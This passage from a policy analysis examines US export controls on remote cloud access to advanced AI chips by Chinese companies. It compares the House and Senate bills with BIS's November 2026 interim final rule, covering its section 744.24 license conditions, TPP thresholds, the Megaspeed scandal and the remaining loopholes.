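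A large cloud company never meets many of its customers, and some of them buy through resellers. Under the House bill, it could be penalized for negligence if it failed to discover something that a careful company would have discovered, even if it knew nothing. BIS can already impose civil penalties on exporters without proving any fault, so a negligence standard is more protective of careful companies than the existing export rule. The Senate bill doesn't mention fault, which could be worse for cloud providers because BIS might apply that stricter rule to them. The House bill is easier to criticize for leaving unclear whose negligence counts than for being too harsh.

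**Compliance.** A license requirement would disrupt the long-standing practice that Wise describes. Cloud companies would have to find out who owns a customer, where its parent company is and which chips it uses. Some would also have to reconsider five- to seven-year contracts. The burden would depend more on the regulation than on the statute. BIS could phase in the requirement and exempt small rentals and, for a time, existing contracts. The largest rentals are the easiest to check, because a provider that dedicates thousands of chips to one customer has a strong commercial reason to know who is paying. BIS's November rule has already unsettled the old practice.

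Egan and Heim feared that a blanket ban would drive Chinese customers to other suppliers, and CSET expected American companies to bear most of the burden of cloud controls. The bill partly addresses CSET's concern because it regulates access to the chip regardless of the provider's nationality. A Chinese customer that switched from an American cloud to a Malaysian one would still be using American chips and would still need a license if BIS required one.

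Moving to a Chinese cloud is harder to prevent. Feith's figures suggest that it would be a poor substitute for now, but the long-term worry remains. Chinese AI companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips will have more reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its products. How much that matters depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If it already sells every chip it can make, extra demand will not help it much in the near term.

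A ban on chip rentals would remove the chance to monitor customers and cut them off, which Egan and Heim saw as the advantage of renting chips over selling them. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against Lawler's bill, which would let BIS license rentals on conditions. BIS could require a provider to keep records, report large training runs and stop service on request. Without such conditions, much of this oversight is possible but not guaranteed, because by Tan's account few providers say they monitor workloads, and a foreign provider has no general duty to tell Washington what it sees.

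**Shell companies and resellers.** Customer checks fail if someone other than the customer on the contract uses the chips, as in Tencent's reported arrangement in Japan and Shenzhen University's purchase of Amazon access.

The House bill has some advantage here because it covers every foreign person. BIS could write rules for a Japanese reseller before anyone had proved that a Chinese company was behind it. Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to connect the access to a person or company from one of the four countries. The bill's test of ultimate ownership would cover a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, but not an independent reseller with no Chinese parent. The features that make the Senate bill less alarming to cloud companies would also make it easier to evade. Concealment would remain possible under either bill, but hiding the user of several thousand chips for months is much harder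 than hiding a $28,000 purchase.

### When some of the chips are for sale

On January 13, 2026, the day after the House vote, BIS eased its policy on selling some AI chips to China. It now reviews license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The change applies to chips with memory bandwidth below a set limit and a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is the EAR's measure of computing power, based on a chip's operations per second and the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the more powerful Blackwell chips that INF Tech rents in Jakarta do not. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume it sells in the United States.

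This complicates Huizenga's argument that a company should not be able to rent what it cannot buy. The argument still works for Blackwell chips, but for the H200 it suggests that a Chinese company should be able to rent the chip on roughly the terms on which it could buy one. A total ban on renting H200s would be odd if BIS were also licensing their sale, particularly since a provider can cut off access to a rented chip, which is impossible after a sale.

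Treating rentals and sales equally would still mean more control than existed in January 2026. Buying an H200 required a license with conditions, but renting one in Malaysia, or even a more powerful Blackwell, ordinarily required no license. Unlicensed rentals could also undermine the cap on sales, because a company that had bought all the chips it was allowed could rent more abroad. Under the bill, BIS could apply the same case-by-case review to rentals and sales.

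However, the new policy might make the risk finding harder to defend. A cloud company could ask how using an H200 poses a serious risk to national security when the government approves the chip's sale to China. BIS could answer that it approves sales only to particular buyers under particular conditions, and that an unlicensed rental has neither safeguard. That answer is reasonably strong under the House bill's "could pose" wording but weaker under the Senate's "has demonstrated" wording.

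Beijing also affects how many chips Chinese companies can buy. Lawfare reports that China has both approved and throttled imports of the chips at issue. A Chinese company that cannot get Beijing's permission to import an H200 may still be able to rent one abroad, since the chip never enters China. US approval of sales therefore does not necessarily reduce demand for rentals.

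## The Commerce Department's own rule, November 2026

Ten months after the House vote, with the bill still in the Senate Banking Committee, BIS used its existing powers to restrict cloud rentals. On November 16, 2026, it announced an interim final rule, a kind of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, and comments are due by January 19, 2027.

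The rule came out amid a scandal about Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The Justice and Commerce departments' joint statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred." Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

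Of the two suspected practices, sending controlled chips to China without a license was already illegal, but renting out chips in Malaysia ordinarily was not. The rule addresses rentals with a new control on data centers and addresses diversion to China with a license requirement for shipments to five countries.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls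 the rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages in a week.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The central provision is a new section of the EAR, numbered 744.24. It is an end-use control, so the need for a license depends on what a company knows about how someone will use the item. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the conditions. A company needs a license when all of these are true:

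1. It exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country a controlled chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology.
2. It knows at the time that a data center will use the item.
3. The data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in aggregate.
4. That computing power is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

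Whether the rule applies depends mainly on the customer's home country, not the data center's location. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, but the rule's main targets are data centers in places like Malaysia and Japan.

Under the EAR, knowledge of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true. BIS also requires exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. A supplier therefore takes a risk if it avoids asking whom a Malaysian buyer will serve. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", which should include sales through intermediaries. In Tencent's reported arrangement in Japan, a supplier of new chips would need a license if it knew that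 Tencent was the final user, even if another company had signed the contract.

A data center may have no Chinese customers when it receives chips but sign one later. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. Section 744.24 makes large-scale service to Chinese companies a restricted end use, so a data center that begins such service needs its own license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

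The rule also removes the usual *de minimis* exemption, under which a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of its value. A foreign manufacturer that builds American chips into its own server cannot rely on the exemption if it knows the server will be put to a restricted use.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. This exception could matter a great deal because Alibaba and ByteDance both rent chips abroad and run businesses that depend on such systems. It may also be hard to police, because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and a provider that does not monitor workloads may have to accept the customer's description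 of its work.

### The threshold in chips

Nvidia's published speed for the H100 is about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, without the shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised figure. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives about 15,800 TPP per chip, so 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 chips.

The threshold allows fewer of the newer chips. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks each perform about 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 40,000 TPP, so 300 chips, just over four racks, reach the threshold. Indosat's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold. Tan judged that cluster far too small to train a new frontier model, so BIS has set the threshold well below the scale of frontier training. Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase of Amazon access would probably fall far below the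 threshold.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits the size of a cluster but not how long a customer can use it. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counted total operations instead, so a customer could eventually cross it with a small cluster.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a large cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. How to count several customers is less clear. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If a data center rented 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms, the total would exceed the threshold, although no single firm would come near it. Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural, which favors adding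 them together, and lists the method of aggregation among the key subjects for public comment.

### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Separately from section 744.24, most shipments of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, whatever the exporter knows about how the chips will be used. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but section 744.24 still applies to them. BIS could now review the shipment in the Malaysian example before the chips left, even if the company had not yet found a Chinese customer. A shipment to Datasection in Japan would not get that automatic review.

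BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new license requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

### Services that began before the rule

Some data centers were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions". BIS states the recommender exception immediately after this requirement, which suggests the exception also applies to existing services.

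The unusual wording probably reflects the limits of a control on shipments and changes of use. Suppose the Shanghai firm began renting its Malaysian chips in 2025 and continues to do so. If nobody ships anything after November 19 and the chips' use does not change, there is no new export or transfer for which BIS can require a license. BIS can still restrict what the data center receives next. It does not specify the restrictions, but it could refuse licenses for new chips or put the operator on the Entity List. Such restrictions would seriously threaten Megaspeed or Indosat if either wanted to keep expanding with American chips. But a company that had finished buying chips could accept the restrictions and continue renting out its existing ones for years.

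BIS's view of whether those earlier rentals were legal is disputed. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies already needed a license to supply advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments "significant but contestable". According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such remote access before the rule.

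Much may depend on the word "for". If a Malaysian company bought chips to serve a single Shanghai customer under a contract it had already signed, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer and needed a license from the start. BIS could make the same argument about INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, since the server maker had found the customer before Indosat bought the racks. Against this argument, the data center company owns and controls the chips, and BIS had told companies since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS would also have had little need for a new license requirement if the old one had already covered these rentals.

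BIS had also reassured some operators in guidance dated May 31, 2026. BIS (2026) repeated that advanced chips for Chinese-headquartered companies need a license anywhere in the world, but said that bona fide data center operators otherwise complying with the EAR did not have to stop using the chips they had. The guidance also mentioned storage, disposal and servicing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. If a provider that relied on this guidance now applies for a license, it gives BIS details of a rental that BIS may consider to have been illegal. If it does not apply, it risks losing access to American chips.

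### Early reactions

Rep. Moolenaar, a cosponsor of Lawler's bill, welcomed the rule on the day BIS announced it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as calling it "an important step", which is more cautious than the headline. He added that the most advanced American AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China. Chinese companies may still be able to rent them, however, because BIS will review license applications under section 744.24 case by case. For buyers in China, BIS reviews applications case by case only for H200-class and weaker chips, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting permission to rent a Blackwell chip than to buy one.

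The first legal analyses focused on compliance. Morrison Foerster says companies had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others, and it expects major effects across several industries. It advises operators with several sites to find out whether BIS might treat those sites as linked, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies raise concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

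### Controlling the chip and controlling the access

The rule applies when someone ships a chip or changes its use. The bill would let BIS regulate remote use of a chip, regardless of when or how the chip arrived. BIS already had authority over exports and transfers, so it could write the rule without the bill. It had used a similar method in January, when it required recipients of H200-class chips in China to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties (Federal Register, 2026). Renting computing power is still not an export in itself, and Wiley reads the November rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

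The difference determines which rentals by Chinese companies the rule can reach:

| Rental | Event that could require a license | Effect of section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, on chips shipped abroad after the rule | The shipment | License required if the exporter knows of the use |
| Above the threshold, on chips already abroad, starting after the rule | The change of use | License required |
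| Above the threshold, on chips already abroad, started before the rule | None if nothing changes | License within 90 days or "future export restrictions" |
| On chips in the United States | None | Apparently no license required |
| Below the threshold, on chips abroad | Shipment or change of use | No license required |

If the Secretary of Commerce made the required risk finding, the House bill would let BIS require a license for remote use in all five cases.

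BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent about chips in the United States. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", while a later passage refers to data centers "wherever located". Even with the broader phrase, the rule probably does not cover a data center in Virginia, because a license is required only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys chips from an American supplier for use in Virginia does none of these. Importing the chips from a factory in Taiwan is also none of these, because a re-export goes from one foreign country to another.

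The Shanghai firm could therefore give up its Malaysian cluster and rent one of any size in Virginia without a license under section 744.24. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have avoided American data centers for fear of US intelligence collection. If so, the rule gives them a reason to reconsider, which some US officials may welcome.

A Chinese company could also split its rentals abroad, for example by renting 250 Blackwell chips from each of four unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and BIS might then treat the sites as linked. It would work better for running a finished model, since each provider could host a separate copy. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but the threshold is a weaker obstacle to running them. BIS could lower the threshold without new legislation,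 but only for chips whose shipment or use it can regulate.

The bill would also let BIS penalize some providers that may not be liable under the rule. Section 744.24 requires knowledge, but the House bill's definition of remote access extends to negligence. A provider that carelessly overlooked a customer's Chinese parent company might not violate the rule if it had no reason to think the connection highly probable.

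The rule, though, covers more than the House bill in two respects. It applies to access to computing power whether or not the customer connects over a network, so it could cover the Chinese engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia and worked on site. It also classifies customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary that rents a large cluster in Malaysia would count as a Chinese customer, although it is not a foreign person under the bill.
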